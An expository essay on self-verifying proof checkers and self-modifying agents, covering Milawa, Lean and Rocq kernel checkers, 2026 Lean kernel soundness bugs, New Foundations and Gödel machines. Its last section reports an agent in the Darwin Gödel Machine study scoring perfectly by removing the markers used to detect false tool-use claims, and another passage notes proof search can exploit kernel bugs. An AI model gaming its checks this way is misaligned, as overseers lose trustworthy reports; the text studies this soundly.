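The designers have proved that for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v₀). This is what v₀ requires of a new version, so a later version can use the same argument to approve its own successor. Each update uses up one cardinal, but it also reduces the number of updates left by one. The number t therefore plays the same role as κ in parametric polymorphism, with nested models in place of a simple countdown.

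One inaccessible cardinal isn't enough because each version has to trust a successor that makes the same kind of assumption, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the outer theory needs stronger assumptions than the inner one. To conclude that the system stays safe through any number of updates, the designers must accept L(t) for every t, although ZFC, if consistent, can't prove even L(1). Fallenstein and Kumar note that the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of inaccessible cardinal, would guarantee L(t) for every t. If there were only a billion inaccessible cardinals, the argument would still cover a billion updates.

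The automation for these proofs works in HOL4, but Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system with it to future work.

### Milawa's replaceable proof checker

Milawa does replace its own proof checker. Jared Davis built it for a doctoral dissertation, finished in 2009 at the University of Texas. Its first checker, which I'll call A, accepts only proofs that spell out every step in a simple first-order logic. A command named "switch" replaces A with a new checker B, but only after A has accepted a proof of this claim:

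If B accepts a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that A accepts.

For example, suppose B has a new rule that goes from "P or Q" to "Q or P". A has no such rule, but it can reach the same conclusion by proving "not-P or P" and combining it with "P or Q". Davis wrote a function that produces this longer proof for any P and Q, then proved in Milawa that A always accepts the function's output. B can now take the short step without anyone running the function because, as Moore explains in *Milawa*, the longer proof only has to exist.

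Milawa goes through ten replacements in this way. The first adds 26 simple rules, and the last turns the checker into a full theorem prover that can rewrite formulas and split problems into cases. Davis summarises the chain as A verifying B, B verifying C, and so on, with each accepting only what A could accept.

The replacements make a large practical difference. One sample proof took almost nine hours to check with the second checker and under three minutes with the eleventh, whose version of the proof was about 300 times smaller. With the first checker, Davis and Myreen couldn't construct the proof in 25 gigabytes of memory. The proof needed for the first replacement alone takes up 1.7 gigabytes.

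### Why Löb's theorem doesn't stop Milawa

Prov_A(φ) means that A accepts a proof of φ, and Prov_B(φ) means that B does. Milawa has to prove Prov_B(φ) → Prov_A(φ). Löb's theorem is about a different sentence, Prov_A(φ) → φ, which goes from provability to truth. If B is an exact copy of A, the sentence Milawa has to prove is trivial, so Milawa can approve copies of itself forever without weakening its logic.

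When B accepts a proof of φ, the kernel records φ as a theorem. Milawa's logic never proves that this step is justified; the designer justifies it by trusting A.

A replacement that passes this test cannot prove anything new. A checker that used Con(A) as an extra axiom would fail, even though anyone who trusts A should accept that axiom. So would a checker that used the axioms of V1 for a symbol that A has no axioms for. The test is the condition that makes a conservative extension safe, applied to a program. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that a future system could instead require a proof that the new checker accepts only true sentences. That would allow stronger successors, but would again require large cardinals or something similar.

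Trusting A also requires more than believing that its logic is consistent. Suppose A used the "self-hating" theory, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Because that theory proves its own inconsistency, it proves that every sentence has a proof. A would therefore approve any replacement, including one that accepted 0 = 0′. The claim that some proof exists is a Σ1 sentence, so A's logic needs to be at least 1-consistent.

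Davis and Myreen settled this by proving in HOL4 that everything provable in Milawa's logic is true. They needed no new axioms, because Milawa's logic is much weaker than HOL. They also proved that the kernel's 1,700 lines of code follow the logic, and verified the machine code of Jitawa, a system they built to run the kernel. Their final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, never proves a false statement, however often it replaces its checker.

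The theorem assumes that HOL4 is correct, that the processor behaves as modeled, and that a small unverified program handles memory, input and output correctly. Milawa takes five days to work through its ten replacements.

### Lean and Rocq

The proof assistants that most mathematicians now use have stronger logics and larger kernels. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. This checker took 59 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

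The longer-term aim is to prove that this checker follows Lean's rules and that the rules are consistent. In 2019 Carneiro showed that an earlier version of Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is. The current version has extra features, so that proof doesn't cover it directly. In 2024 several basic facts about the rules were still conjectures, including that any two types of the same expression are equal by Lean's rules. Carneiro published a proof of this but later found an error. The consistency argument still holds because it can be made without that proof, but a proof that the checker is correct will need these facts in some form.

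Lean's checking procedure also fails to terminate on some inputs. Carneiro's checker stops after 1,000 nested calls of a certain kind, a limit high enough for it to check all of Mathlib.

MetaRocq does a similar job for Rocq, the proof assistant known as Coq until 2025. It includes a checker proved to accept exactly what Rocq's rules allow. The proof assumes that every computation in Rocq's logic ends. That assumption would imply that the logic is consistent, so Rocq can't be expected to prove it. As of Carneiro's 2024 comparison, MetaRocq also took for granted the test that Rocq uses to reject circular definitions, a part of the kernel where earlier bugs had allowed contradictions.

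### Kernel bugs in 2026

In 2026, several bugs in Lean's kernel let it accept a proof of False, Lean's standard contradiction. On July 22, Lean (2026) released a fix for one of them, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Checking the proof with comparator, a tool for proofs from untrusted sources, avoided the problem.

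Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple process on whole numbers. The disproof relied on an error in how the kernel handled one kind of recursive definition. According to the developers' account, which skybrian reposted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on July 28, and a fix followed within an hour of the report. Lean (2026) warned that this bug worked even against comparator.

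A second checker helps, but a false proof can still get past both. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, didn't have the same bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit that bug together with an unrelated one in nanoda, so that both programs would accept it. Nanoda also accepted a false proof that used another kernel bug, which Lean has since fixed. The developers believe that kernel bug did not affect Carneiro's checker.

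A proof that Lean's logic is consistent can't reveal these errors, because they are in the code and not in the rules it is supposed to follow. They matter particularly for an agent that searches for proofs automatically, because a search that stops at the first text the kernel accepts may find one that exploits a bug before it finds a valid proof.

Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct because of a bug in a function that extracts parts of a text. Trail of Bits contrasts this proof with the very long one by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If AI can write formal proofs that large, verifying a system like Milawa should need much less specialist labour than it once did.

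### A model for New Foundations

Lean has also settled a case where the consistency of the axioms was seriously in doubt. In 1937 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed New Foundations, a set theory with a set of everything, which ZFC rules out. To avoid the usual paradoxes, Quine allowed a formula to define a set only if we can number its variables so that in every part of the form "x is a member of y", y's number is exactly one higher than x's. The formula "x is not a member of x" fails this test, so there is no set of all sets that aren't members of themselves.

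For more than seventy years, nobody could find a contradiction in New Foundations or prove that there was none. Ernst Specker gave some reason to worry in 1953, when he showed that the theory refutes the axiom of choice. Randall Holmes announced a consistency proof around 2010, but it was so intricate that other mathematicians had trouble checking it. Sky Wilshaw completed a Lean version of the proof's difficult part in 2024.

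The proof builds a model of tangled type theory. Holmes had shown in 1995 that New Foundations is consistent if tangled type theory is. In tangled type theory, sets come in levels, and a set can have members at every lower level. Its members at any one of those levels are enough to determine the whole set. The hard part is satisfying this condition for all levels at once, and Lean checked a construction that does it. The step from tangled type theory to New Foundations is an ordinary proof on paper.

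An agent would apply the same kind of test to a weaker successor. Lean's logic is strong enough to describe a model of Quine's New Foundations and prove that the axioms hold in it. Anyone who trusts Lean's logic and its kernel therefore has good reason to believe that New Foundations is consistent. The model gives no reason to think that the axioms describe sets as mathematicians ordinarily understand them.

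### Gödel machines with and without proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require a proof before every change to itself. The proof would have to cover the machine's hardware, environment and future behaviour, which is a much larger task than verifying a proof checker.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent and keeps a growing archive of that agent's descendants. At each step it picks an agent from the archive, has the agent modify its own code, and runs the new version on programming problems. A new version can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, as long as it can still edit code, because its own descendants may be better.

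The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Such a system never tries to prove that a change is good, so no theorem about provability limits it, but its test results are evidence only about similar problems.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect false claims. A Gödel machine could make the same mistake with a valid proof. If its reward axioms defined honesty as the absence of detected false claims, it could prove that removing the markers raises its utility, and those axioms could still have a model.
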